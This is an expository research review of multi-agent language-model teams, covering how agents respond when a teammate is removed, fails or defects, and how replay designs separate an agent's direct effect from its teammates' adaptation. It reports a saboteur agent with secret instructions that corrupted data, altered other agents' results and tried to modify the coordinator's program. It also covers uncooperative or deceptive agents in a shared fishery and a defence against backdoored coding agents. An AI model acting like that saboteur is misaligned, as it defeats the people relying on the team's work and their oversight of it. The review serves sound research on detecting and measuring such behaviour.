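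One language model played with five scripted partners and was not told that they were scripted. When the partners contributed nothing, the model could not reach the target alone. It had some reason to contribute at first because, as far as it knew, the partners might change their behaviour. But after six or seven rounds the target was out of reach whatever anyone did, so any further contributions were wasted.

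| Model | Units given with copies of itself | Partners give nothing | Of these, given after the outcome was settled | Partners give the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.8 | 0.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 29.9 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 32.9 |

Only Qwen3-235B compensated. It gave 11.5 units more than usual, though to no effect. Grok 4.20 gave over 30 units whatever its partners did, which is close to ignoring them. The other three models gave up, and almost stopped contributing once the target was out of reach. (The game did not display the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may explain some of the late contributions.)

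A team can also succeed despite a bad member without changing its behaviour. In groups of six, Qwen3-235B usually gives 2 units per round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents gave almost exactly 2 units per round, so one missing contribution left the pool short. They could not compensate because all agents choose at the same time and the contribution was missing in the final round. Groups made up mostly of Claude Haiku or Grok agents still reached the target with a Qwen member because they were already giving more than necessary. The success rate alone would not distinguish this surplus from compensation.

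Smaller models respond less to their teammates. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) told Qwen 2.5 models how much the other players in a similar game gave on average, then asked how much they would contribute. For every extra token the others gave, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more, depending on the sampling temperature. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. An agent whose contribution barely changed with the others' would hardly react to a teammate that stopped contributing.

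### One greedy agent in a shared fishery

GovSim simulates agents sharing a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, and the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used their GovSim simulation to test what happens when a selfish newcomer joins four agents that have had three months to settle on a sustainable catch. With GPT-4o agents, the number of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months fell from eight in 15 to five in 15. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first, and the original agents persuaded it in discussion to take less without changing their own behaviour.

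*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effect in a game where five agents decide how much to give to a common pool. An agent cooperates if it gives anything at all. When one Qwen Plus agent played with four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, cooperation stayed at 99.5% over 20 rounds. Groups made up only of Qwen agents cooperated 0% of the time without messages and 62% with them. The 62% is the fairer comparison because the mixed group could also exchange messages. Other mixed groups contained both Qwen and Grok 3, another model that tends not to contribute. When there was no manager to punish these two models, both drifted towards giving nothing. Persuasion may therefore need a large majority of cooperative agents.

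In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) made one of four GovSim agents uncooperative, using six strategies that included greed, deception, threats and panic buying. Fully cooperative teams of GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini agents survived all 12 rounds in every run, but with an uncooperative member they lasted 6.0 and 5.2 rounds on average, respectively. Overall, the researchers found that such behaviour can cause collapse within 1 to 7 rounds. Cooperative teams using the other four models were already unreliable, and those using Mistral-7B collapsed after one round with or without an uncooperative agent.

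A small amount of compensation could have prevented some of these collapses. The cooperative GPT teams caught 10 tons per agent each month. Suppose one agent starts taking 25 tons and the other three carry on as before:

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

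If the other three had cut their catches from 10 tons to 8, the total would have been 49 tons, the lake would have refilled every month, and the fishery would have lasted the full year. Cutting back works only against a fixed demand. An agent that takes half the lake or more leaves the others nothing they can safely catch.

Kulshreshtha and colleagues do not report the cooperative agents' catches separately, but their measure of overuse, the share of all catches above the sustainable level, gives a minimum for how often those agents took too much. The uncooperative agent, one of four, can account for at most 25% of catches. In the GPT-4.1-mini teams, 34.4% of catches were too large, so the three cooperative agents must have made oversized catches equal to at least 9.4% of the total. That is at least one in eight of their own catches, compared with none when everyone cooperated.

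This doesn't show that they became greedy, because the sustainable level falls as the lake empties, and an agent that kept catching 10 tons would eventually exceed it. The overuse could come from ignoring the change, from retaliation, or from a rush to catch the last fish. Telling these explanations apart would require the agents' individual catches and messages.

The uncooperative agent and its teammates adapted to each other, as a language model revised the rest of the agent's plan after every round in light of the conversation. One of the six strategies was retaliation, in which the agent cooperated until someone exceeded a limit and then took very large catches. Teams survived longest with this strategy because the agent had to wait for a violation.

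Cooperative agents also cannot respond to behaviour they do not recognise. In the 2026 version of the paper, Kulshreshtha and colleagues tested detection methods based on language models. These methods caught some of the uncooperative behaviours but largely missed others.

### Checking a teammate that has failed before

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures how long one agent's errors affect the others after the errors stop. Four agents play a series of games in which they must enter a four-part password to escape a room. Each agent knows the answer to one puzzle. It can pay a coin to check another agent's puzzle for itself, or volunteer a password. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

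Three of the agents run on the same model, and the fourth follows a script that makes it give wrong answers in chosen games. The other three are not told about these failures, so they must infer them from conflicting answers or a volunteer's death. They carry a running summary from one game to the next.

Chen interprets fewer checks as more trust, and compares each model with copies of itself that have no memory of earlier games. The table covers only games in which the scripted agent was right, and shows the average number of checks per game and the share aimed at that agent. Checking all four puzzles equally often would give a share of 25%.

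| Model | Checks: no memory | Checks: always reliable | Checks: failed in game 1 | Share: no memory | Share: failed in game 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24.3% | 24.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 23.6% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3.0% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14.4% | 19.8% |
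| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 25.6% | 21.7% |

The first four models learned to check a reliable partner's team much less. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking at nearly the same rate whatever happened.

Chen distinguishes models that respond to one early failure by singling out the culprit (GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) from models that respond by checking the whole team again (the two Claude models). This description fits GPT-5.1, which aimed almost half its checks at the culprit, and Opus, which checked more but spread its checks evenly. It fits the other two less well. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the culprit only slightly more than an equal share of its checks, which counts as targeting because without memory it almost never checked the culprit's puzzle. Sonnet behaved almost exactly as it did with a partner that never failed.

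Chen also varied the timing of the failures in a series of 11 games. The table gives the share of checks aimed at the scripted agent.

| Games with failures | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | 24.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 52.7% | 57.3% |
| 1 and 5 | 36.8% | 23.7% |
| 4 and 5 | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 59.4% | 44.8% |

The models were much more suspicious of an agent that failed twice in a row at the start than of one whose two failures were separated, even though the separated schedule includes a more recent failure. Chen suggests that adjacent failures lead the models to a simple conclusion, that the agent is unreliable, which they then keep. The models made almost the same total number of checks under both schedules, so the difference was in which agents they checked.

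The averages slightly overstate the contrast for Opus. All nine games in the average followed both failures when the failures came in games 1 and 2, but three of the nine followed only the first when they came in games 1 and 5. If Opus aimed a quarter of its checks at the culprit in those three games, it aimed about 43% at the culprit in the other six, still below 52.7%. This correction makes almost no difference for Sonnet.

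Adjacency does not fully explain the results, however. A third adjacent failure raised the share for Opus but lowered it for Sonnet. For Opus, adjacent failures in games 4 and 5 drew less suspicion than separated ones, although the average for the adjacent case includes three games played before any failure. Chen ran each schedule only ten times per model, with simple arithmetic puzzles.

Teammates remained suspicious of the faulty agent long after it stopped failing. By games 9 to 11, a scripted agent that had failed in games 1 and 2 had played at least six games without a mistake, but Opus still aimed 55% of its checks at it and GPT-5.1 aimed 82%. The teammates' summaries still contained the earlier games. An experimenter who wants to reuse the team for another test therefore has to clear the other agents' memories as well as restore the faulty agent, or the first intervention will influence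 the second.

More checking does not always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents made the most checks in the runs with failures, but they survived only 43.8% of the time, and 99% of their deaths happened because no agent volunteered a password.

### Replacing a compromised agent with a clean copy

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence for teams of agents that write programs. Some of the coders behave normally until certain requests trigger malicious behaviour. The defence replaces an untrustworthy agent with a fresh copy that has the same role and the same links to other agents, but none of the old agent's memory.

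The defence gives each agent a trust score

T = α / (α + β)

where α grows with every safe message and β with every unsafe one. An unsafe message adds far more to β than a safe one adds to α. Suppose α is 19 and β is 1, so that T is 0.95. If an unsafe message adds 10 to β, T falls to 0.63, and the agent needs 190 more safe messages to return to 0.95. When T falls below 0.3, the defence replaces the agent.

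In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the coder's score fell below the threshold at turn 69. Its replacement had a score of about 0.95 within three turns. This is little evidence that the team trusted the replacement, because the defence calculates the score and starts a new copy with a clean record. Li and colleagues did not measure how the other agents treated it.

The remaining agents might still have reacted to the old agent. The defence deletes the compromised agent's memory, but the others may still have its messages in their contexts. If they regard the copy as the same agent, suspicion like that in Chen's experiment could persist, as could the influence of any bad message they relied on. One could test this by giving the copy either the old agent's name or a new one and counting how often its teammates check its work.

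Teams using DynaTrust completed 84.9% of their harmless tasks, almost the same as the 85.4% completed without any defence. A stricter policy that isolated agents at the first violation lowered this to 66.5%. DynaTrust both tolerates occasional violations and replaces agents with clean copies. It wrongly flagged only 2.2% of harmless tasks, compared with 15.3% under the strict policy, so its higher completion rate may come mostly from fewer false alarms and little from the clean copies.

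### A saboteur among coding agents

A small experiment shows both deference and retaliation in the same kind of team. The blog post *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes six agents running on gpt-5.1-codex-mini that wrote a scientific report about random networks. One coordinated the work, one audited it, three ran simulations and one analysed the results. In six runs, one agent had secret instructions that presented harmful changes to the data as scientific standards. Five control runs had no saboteur. The coordinator assigned the other roles at random, so the saboteur's job varied.

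When the team detected a change, the coordinator or auditor first objected and asked for a correction. What happened next depended on the run:

- **The saboteur analysed the results.** The auditor objected to an undocumented change. The saboteur documented it but kept it, and the auditor accepted this. The agents deferred to a written justification, much as agents in debates often accept a wrong answer that comes with plausible reasoning.
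- **The saboteur ran a simulation.** In one run, it refused repeated orders to correct its code. The analyst then left out its data, and the team submitted an incomplete report.
- **The saboteur ran a simulation and fought back.** In another run, the coordinator wrote a program that automatically reversed the saboteur's changes. The saboteur wrote one that altered the other agents' results, then tried to modify the coordinator's program.
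- **The saboteur was the auditor.** It changed the code of all the main simulations. Its teammates reversed the changes, but it reimposed them, and the final data were corrupt.

The coordinator's program is the clearest case of retaliation here, though it was meant to protect the report, not to punish the saboteur. It came only after objections had failed and was possible only because the agents could edit each other's files. Some of the other resistance came from the agents' assigned roles, since the coordinator had instructions to make sure everyone did their job and the auditor to check the work. The agents had no instructions to write programs against each other.

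The experiment had only six sabotage runs, with one model and one task, so it can show that these responses occur but not how often. It also cannot establish that the saboteur's role determined the response, because each role occurred in only a few runs.

Other experiments suggest that language-model agents seldom punish one another. *Corrupted by Reasoning* reports that, in games where players could both punish and reward, humans punished 1.66 times for every reward and the models between 0.00 and 0.88 times. Teo found that Qwen 2.5 agents even punished players who had contributed, and that the option to punish had little effect on how much anyone gave.

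## Why adaptation by the remaining agents blurs the verdict

Intervening on one agent removes or spoils its work, and may also lead the other agents to compensate, check more, defer or retaliate. The team's score combines both effects, so the score alone can't show how much the agent was contributing or whether it was a separate part.

### Direct and adaptation effects

The direct effect of an intervention is the change in the result it would cause if the other agents behaved as before. The adaptation effect is the further change that comes from their response. Write V(intact) for the intact team's expected score, V(unadapted) for its score with one agent changed and the others behaving as before, and V(adapted) for its score once the others respond. Then

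V(adapted) − V(intact) = [V(unadapted) − V(intact)] + [V(adapted) − V(unadapted)]

total effect = direct effect + adaptation effect

The direct effect and the adaptation effect always add up to the total effect of removing the agent, because V(unadapted) cancels out. But an ordinary removal experiment measures only V(intact) and V(adapted), so it can determine the total but not the two effects separately.

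Two invented cases show how misleading the total can be. In one, a researcher removes the planner from the programming team. The coder receives no plan, so it writes its own, and the score falls only from 0.80 to 0.74. If the coder had kept turning its input straight into code, the score would have fallen to 0.50.

In the other case, the researcher removes a reviewer whose comments rarely change the program. Losing the comments alone would leave the score at 0.75. But the tester treats an unreviewed program as unfinished and keeps sending it back, so the coder rewrites working code until the budget runs out, and the actual score is 0.40.

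| | Planner removed | Reviewer removed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact team | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent removed, others unchanged | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Agent removed, others adapted | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Direct effect | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Adaptation effect | +0.24 | −0.35 |
| Total effect | −0.06 | −0.40 |

The reviewer's total effect is almost seven times the planner's, but its direct effect is only a sixth of the planner's. An engineer who saw only the scores might drop the planner and upgrade the reviewer, even though telling the tester that reviews are optional would recover most of the reviewer's apparent contribution.

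The total is still the right figure for an engineer who wants to run the team without the planner, provided that the coder keeps writing plans, which is not guaranteed. In El Kandoussi's group chats, the rate at which agents responded to a missing teammate varied almost sixfold with details such as the order of the agents. An average can also hide unreliable compensation. For example, an adaptation effect of +0.24 could mean that the coder makes up the whole loss in 80% of runs and none of it in the rest.

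The phrase "behaved as before" also needs a precise meaning. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction for the parts of a single language model, and defines the direct effect of changing one part by holding every other part at its value in the intact run. In the programming team, this would mean keeping the coder's program word for word. Removing the planner would then have no direct effect, because the plan affects the result only through the program. The figure of −0.30 instead assumes that the coder works the same way but receives a different input.

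Holding the other agents' messages fixed makes more sense in a debate, where each agent's vote counts directly towards the result. In the earlier example with an empty seat, the group got 4 fewer questions right because of the adversary's own vote and 26 fewer because of its influence on the other two agents.

### Self-repair inside a single model

Researchers who remove parts of a single language model face the same problem, but they can measure it more exactly. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score, called a logit, for every possible next word fragment. Because the outputs add up, a researcher can calculate how much one part contributes directly to a logit, then remove that part and compare its contribution with how much the logit actually drops.

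McGrath and colleagues removed individual layers from a seven-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They expected each removal to lower the leading answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since it might also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

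*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studies attention heads, which are parts of a layer. It defines self-repair as the total change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution, the same subtraction that gives the adaptation effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

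They found that self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one word fragment to the next. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head. They call it "downstream breakage" when later parts do worse because of the removal, as the tester and coder do in the reviewer case.

Self-repair does not always involve one part taking over from another. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of it to a step that merely rescales the running total. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that no part switches on in response to a removal. Instead of deleting a signal, they weakened it in steps, in four models that judged whether statements were true. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded along a straight line:

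contribution = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the strength of the signal (1 when intact, 0 when removed), "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed number. For 52 components, γ was negative, so the signal shifted their contributions against the model's answer. If "own" is 0.2 and γ is −1, a component contributes −0.8 with the signal intact and 0.2 with it removed. This increase of 1.0 looks like the component compensating for the removal, but it follows the same rule in both cases.

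Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words for truth and falsity, and they claim a linear relationship only within the signal's natural range. The result may not explain all self-repair, but it shows that a part can seem to compensate without changing the rule it follows. This matters for agents too, because their weights don't change either.

### What an unchanged score can mean

If removing an agent leaves the score unchanged, there are at least three possible explanations. The effects in the last row are again invented.

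| Explanation | Direct effect | Adaptation effect | Other agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: another agent was already doing the same work | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Ignored: the others never used its messages | 0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Compensated: the others took over its work | −0.30 | +0.30 | Changed |

These explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whether the agents are separate parts. If the missing agent was redundant or ignored, the others carry on as before, as independent mechanisms would. If they compensated, at least one of them changed what it does. (A small loss can also disappear in the noise, and the removal of a harmful agent can bring a direct gain that the others' confusion cancels.)

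A redundant agent may do nothing until another one fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, study this effect among the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a sentence where Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, three heads help the model answer "Mary". Removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated for most of the loss. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each group alone.

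Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part in every measurement of an intact model's individual parts. Someone who removed only the backup would see no change and might conclude that it was useless. To keep the backups from masking the loss, the researchers removed the three main heads while holding the backups they had identified at their original outputs. The model's preference for the right name fell sharply.

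Separating direct and adaptation effects reveals compensation, but it does not distinguish a redundant agent from an ignored one, because both effects are zero in either case. Corrupting the agent's messages can help tell them apart. In the medical team that Jiang, Zhu and Zhu studied, the risk assessor accounted for little of the loss from deletions but much of the loss from errors, so the other agents evidently used its messages. It is unclear whether another agent had been assessing the risk all along or began only when no assessment arrived.

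### How the remaining agents re-couple

The remaining agents may also start to depend on one another in new ways, which is called re-coupling. Suppose the programming team includes a writer who drafts the user manual, and all the agents post their messages to a conversation they can all see. In the intact team, the coder and the writer both work from the plan, and neither uses the other's messages. The researcher then removes the planner.

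1. **The conversation changes.** It no longer contains a plan.
2. **Each remaining agent reads the changed conversation.** The writer has only the user's request to work from, and drafts a manual that lists the features the program should have.
3. **Their roles shift.** The coder has no plan, so it uses the writer's list as its specification. The writer is now doing the planner's job.
4. **A new dependence forms.** If the writer leaves out a feature, the coder leaves it out too. While there was a plan, the manual had no effect on the program.

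The topology between these two agents has not changed, since the writer could always send messages to the coder, but the coder now uses them. An experiment that changes the manual would therefore find that the program changes too, which it would not have found in the intact team. Removing the planner was meant to reveal the team's structure, but it changed which agents depend on each other.

Re-coupling also changes how much each agent appears to matter. Deleting the writer from the intact team would not affect the program, but deleting it after the planner has gone could lower the score from 0.74 back to 0.50 if all the compensation came through the manual.

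Gong and colleagues use this pattern to find backups, by measuring how much more a part matters once others are missing. *Agents that Matter* covers every combination of deletions, so its results would allow the same comparison for agents. But an agent can become more important without any re-coupling. Two agents that independently solve the same tasks each become vital when the other is removed, even if they never read each other's messages. To show re-coupling, an experiment would have to change the manual and check whether the program changes, both with and without the planner.

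Agents can also adapt to each other's adaptations. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models systems in which each agent's activity depends on how active the others are, so total activity settles at a balance point rather than being a simple sum. Suppose two agents each make one check per task, plus half as many checks as the other makes. Both settle at two checks. If an intervention leads one of them to add a check, they settle at about 3.3 and 2.7, so the one added check raises the total by two. Each agent's share of the adaptation effect therefore can't be interpreted separately from the other's.

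### Two meanings of "mechanism"

Whether an agent behaves as before depends on what counts as its mechanism. The mechanism could be the fixed rule that turns the agent's full context into a probability for each possible message. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) models each part of an agent system in this way, with a fixed function that gives the part's next state from its current state, its action, the states of the parts that influence it, and unobserved factors. Goyal and Bengio similarly treat causal mechanisms as the stable part of knowledge and the values of variables as the part that changes.

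On this view, the conversation is a variable, and an agent's rule for responding to it stays the same as long as the agent's weights do. Intervening on one agent never changes another agent's weights, so every agent passes the test of independence, including both a coder that ignores bad plans and one that overwrites the planner's files in retaliation. The test therefore provides no information about a particular team.

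The other answer is that the mechanism is the agent's behaviour on its task, such as how the coder turns a request and a plan into a program. This description leaves out the rest of the conversation. If h stands for that history, p for the fixed rule and q for the behaviour, then

q(program | request, plan) = Σ_h p(program | request, plan, h) × P(h | request, plan)

An agent's behaviour, q, is the average of its fixed rule, p, over the histories that occur. Removing or corrupting another agent changes which histories occur, so it can change q while p stays the same.

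Suppose a coder checks 10% of plans when the history contains no errors and 90% when it contains one. If 5% of histories contain an error, the coder checks 14% of plans. If a faulty planner raises that share to 50%, the coder checks half of them, including good plans of the kind it used to accept.

In Chen's password game, GPT-5.1 agents checked more often after a partner's early failure, even in games in which the partner was right. They pass the test under the first definition, because the rule that turned their summaries of earlier games into decisions stayed the same, but they fail under the second because their behaviour changed.

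Almost any agent that reads its teammates' messages can fail the behavioural test, because some change in the conversation is likely to affect its work. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of adaptation to define agents, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A mouse that learns the cheese has moved will look on the other side, whereas a rock blocking a pipe will not adjust if the pipe gets wider. They conclude that the principle of independent mechanisms does not hold for an agent's decision rule.

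Language-model agents are hard to classify under this definition. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by trial and error is generally not an agent once training ends, because it is frozen and can no longer adapt. A language model's weights are frozen too, but its behaviour can change in response to what it reads. Whether it counts as adapting therefore depends on whether "policy" means the fixed rule set by the weights or the behaviour itself.

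### Interventions that the others cannot see

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies, which the agents can take into account, from interventions made afterwards, when it is too late to adapt.

In their example, a firm's hiring system decides whether to offer a worker a job after seeing whether the worker went to university, which can be a sign of hard work. If someone forces the worker to attend without the firm's knowledge, the system applies its existing policy. If the firm knows that a lottery decides who attends, attendance is no longer a sign of hard work, and the system's best policy is to offer everyone a job.

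The direct effect is the effect of an intervention when the other agents cannot adapt to it. The total effect also includes their adaptation. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) adds the case in which only some agents can see the intervention. This is common in teams with an orchestrator, which may see that a worker is missing when the other workers do not. The measured effect then includes both the orchestrator's adaptation and the workers' responses to its changed instructions.

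But in these models, choosing a policy and carrying it out are separate stages. A language-model agent does both when it reads its context and writes a message, so the researcher still has to decide where one ends and the other begins.

### Fixing a time scale or a set of inputs

A researcher could respond by judging an agent only over a fixed period. Kenton and colleagues give their mouse many attempts at finding the cheese. The mouse can adapt to a change that lasts through all the attempts, but not to a change in a single attempt if it learns only from earlier ones. In the programming team, the researcher could clear every agent's memory and observe a single task. This would keep suspicion from carrying over between tasks the way it did in Chen's games.

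However, a language-model agent can adapt within one message. A coder that finds no plan can write one at the start of the same reply as the program, which leaves no earlier message in which to observe how it behaves before adapting. The verdict can also depend on how long the agents are observed, because agents that don't change their behaviour in one game may change it over ten.

A better reply is to state in advance which inputs an agent's work should depend on. For the coder, these might be the request, the plan and the latest test report. The earlier test of independence then holds only these three inputs fixed. A coder that receives nothing else passes automatically, but one that reads the whole conversation may fail.

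The result depends on which inputs the researcher lists. If the list includes the whole conversation, every agent passes, and if it leaves out the plan, the coder fails simply for following instructions. Kenton and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their own method, where a variable may count as a decision or not depending on which other variables the model includes. For most teams, though, the researcher can avoid an arbitrary list by using what the designer has already written down about what each agent should work from.

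A more serious problem is that after the planner is removed, there may be no earlier behaviour to compare with the coder's, because the intact team may never have worked without a plan. Replacing or corrupting the planner avoids this, because the new planner will sometimes write the same plan as the old one, and the coder's responses to that plan can be compared. Removal is therefore better for studying what an agent contributes than for testing whether it is a separate part.

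A researcher who has specified the inputs and the time scale can ask a definite question: does the coder write the same programs after the intervention, given the same request, plan and test report, and no memory of earlier tasks? The answer applies only to those inputs and that period, and it is a matter of degree, since a coder's habits may change a little or a lot.

### Whether separate causes must be separable

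Philosophers disagree about whether distinct causes must pass a test of this kind. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, defend the principle that once a variable's direct causes are known, only its own effects provide further information about it. This principle underlies much causal research, and they argue that anyone who thinks causes are a means of controlling their effects is committed to it. Their argument relies on modularity, roughly the idea that one can disrupt a single causal relation in a system and leave the others intact.

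Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, replies that many ordinary causal systems are not modular. In a toaster, a lever causes the bread rack to move and also breaks an electrical circuit. Because the rack is bolted to the lever, nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster works properly. Cartwright also considers the philosopher Arthur Fine's suggestion that defenders of modularity confuse a convenient test for causation with what makes a causal claim true.

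The dispute continued for several years. Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in their argument and restated it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, called their proof invalid, and *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) found that the argument supports only a weaker conclusion. The philosopher Sandra Mitchell has raised a related difficulty about gene knockouts. Other genes may reorganise after one stops working, so the missing gene may have had a function even if the animal looks healthy.

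If removing the planner always changes how the coder works, then removal is a poor test of whether the two are separate, whoever is right about causation in general. The change does not show that they are a single part, just as bolting a lever to a rack does not make them one object.

Agents are easy to separate because each one learns about its teammates only through its context. A researcher can remove the planner and still show the coder a recorded conversation in which the planner is present.

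## Designs that separate an agent's loss from the others' adaptation

In a replay, the researcher restores a recorded run to a chosen point, changes one thing and runs the rest again. The agents see the recorded conversation up to that point, so replays of the same recording are identical until the change, whereas ordinary runs can differ from the first message onwards.

### When a replay is exact

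To test a plan in the programming team, a researcher would restore the team to its state just after the planner finished, substitute a different plan, let the coder and tester continue, and score the final program with the hidden tests. Repeating this from the same point shows how often the new plan leads to success.

The result is only as good as the recording. *The Trace Is the State* gives the exact condition. Let τ be the recorded part of the run, S the complete state of the system at that point, and a the inserted message. A replay is exact if, for every message a that the researcher wants to test,

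P(later messages, score | do(a), τ) = P(later messages, score | do(a), S)

An exact replay produces different text from the original because the models still sample their words at random. But each replay draws from the right distribution, so the average over many replays approaches the true value.

The recording therefore has to include everything that affects the rest of the run, except what the software can redraw from the same distribution. For example, a search tool that returns results in random order can run again, which adds noise but no bias. Anything that can't be redrawn and isn't recorded, such as a customer database that the coder changed and nobody can change back, is hidden state, and the guarantee no longer holds. In practice, the software has to log the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool call, the contents of any lasting memory, and each decision about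 which agent acts next.

A researcher can also check that a run was restored correctly. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop in which every tool gives the same result whenever the state is the same. Their software restores a run by repeating each recorded action from the start. Before it changes anything, it confirms that every tool result matches the original byte for byte.

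The language models are harder to restore. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that models on shared servers can give different outputs even at temperature 0, so his software reports how often a replayed model repeats its recorded action. A model on the researcher's own machine replays exactly if it uses a fixed random seed and handles one request at a time.

### Why deletion shifts what the others read

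*The Trace Is the State* also proves a result about deleting an agent. Compare the contexts that the coder receives when the planner works normally with those it receives when the plan is missing. The total variation distance, TV, between these two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Let V(c) be the team's expected score when the coder reads context c, and osc(V) the gap between the highest and lowest values of V. Then

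B = average V with the planner − average V without it

|B| ≤ osc(V) × TV

If the plan appears word for word in the coder's context, TV is at least 1 minus the probability that the planner sends an empty plan without intervention.

Suppose the planner does that in 2% of runs, so that TV is 0.98. The coder succeeds 90% of the time with the best context it could receive and 50% with the worst, so osc(V) is 0.4 and B can be at most about 0.39. In the earlier example, removing the planner lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.74, which makes B 0.06. A thousand more runs would make the estimate of B more precise but would not reduce B itself. If the coder ignored what it read about the plan, V would be constant and B would be 0, even though the contexts would differ as much as before.

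*The Trace Is the State* calls B a bias because it aims to measure how good one message was compared with others the same agent could have sent. Deletion instead measures the value of having the agent at all, which adds the same amount to the credit of every message at that point. This preserves the messages' ranking but makes comparisons between agents misleading, because the added amount differs for each agent.

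B is the right measure for an engineer who wants to know how much worse the system would perform without the planner. But it combines the direct effect of the removal with the effect of the other agents' adaptation, and more deletion runs cannot separate them.

The experimenters measured B on 150 mathematics problems with a team in which a Reasoner advises an Actor and a Verifier checks the Actor's solution. They deleted the Reasoner's message. On the 52 problems where that message strongly influenced the answer and some versions of it worked better than others, B averaged only +0.02, but its average absolute value was 0.20. On the other 98 problems, the average absolute value was 0.135. Noise could account for much of these absolute values. If a team has a 50% chance of success with or without the message, and the experimenters run it 16 times each way, chance alone produces an average gap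 of about 0.14.

### Substituting one message

*The Trace Is the State* proposes an alternative that keeps the agent and changes only what it wrote. The software samples several messages from the same agent in the same context, runs the team to the end several times after each, and compares the average scores. Suppose four sampled plans lead to success in four, three, two and one of four reruns. The best plan scores 1.00 and the other three average 0.50, so its credit is the difference, 0.50.

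The experimenters tested this on a two-agent mathematics team, with four messages at each decision point and four reruns per message. The resulting ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 fresh reruns per message. Two such reference rankings had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so four reruns did almost as well as 16. A critic, a model trained to predict a message's value from its text, reached only 0.29. It still did worse than the reruns when trained on up to four times as much data, though it was a small model and a larger one might do better.

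Both correlations are for rankings of alternative messages from one agent. Running the alternatives was much more accurate than predicting their value. The experiment did not rank messages or agents by deletion, so it doesn't show that substitution is more accurate than deletion.

The method also ranks the opening agent's messages less reliably in long chains. When the experimenters split the reruns in half and ranked the messages using each half separately, the two rankings correlated at 0.64 in the two-agent chain, 0.15 in a five-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain. The opening agent in the longest chain only restates the problem, so its choice of wording has little effect to measure.

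Substitution isolates the effect of what an agent wrote on one occasion. The coder still reads the kind of plan it normally receives, so it does not have to adapt to a missing planner. But substitution cannot measure the value of the planner's role. If all of the planner's plans are equally good, each gets zero credit, even if the team would fail without a plan.

### Placebo runs

A failed run can succeed when it is rerun, even if the researcher has changed nothing. Researchers can measure how often this happens with placebo runs, which replay the original run with the original message or action in place.

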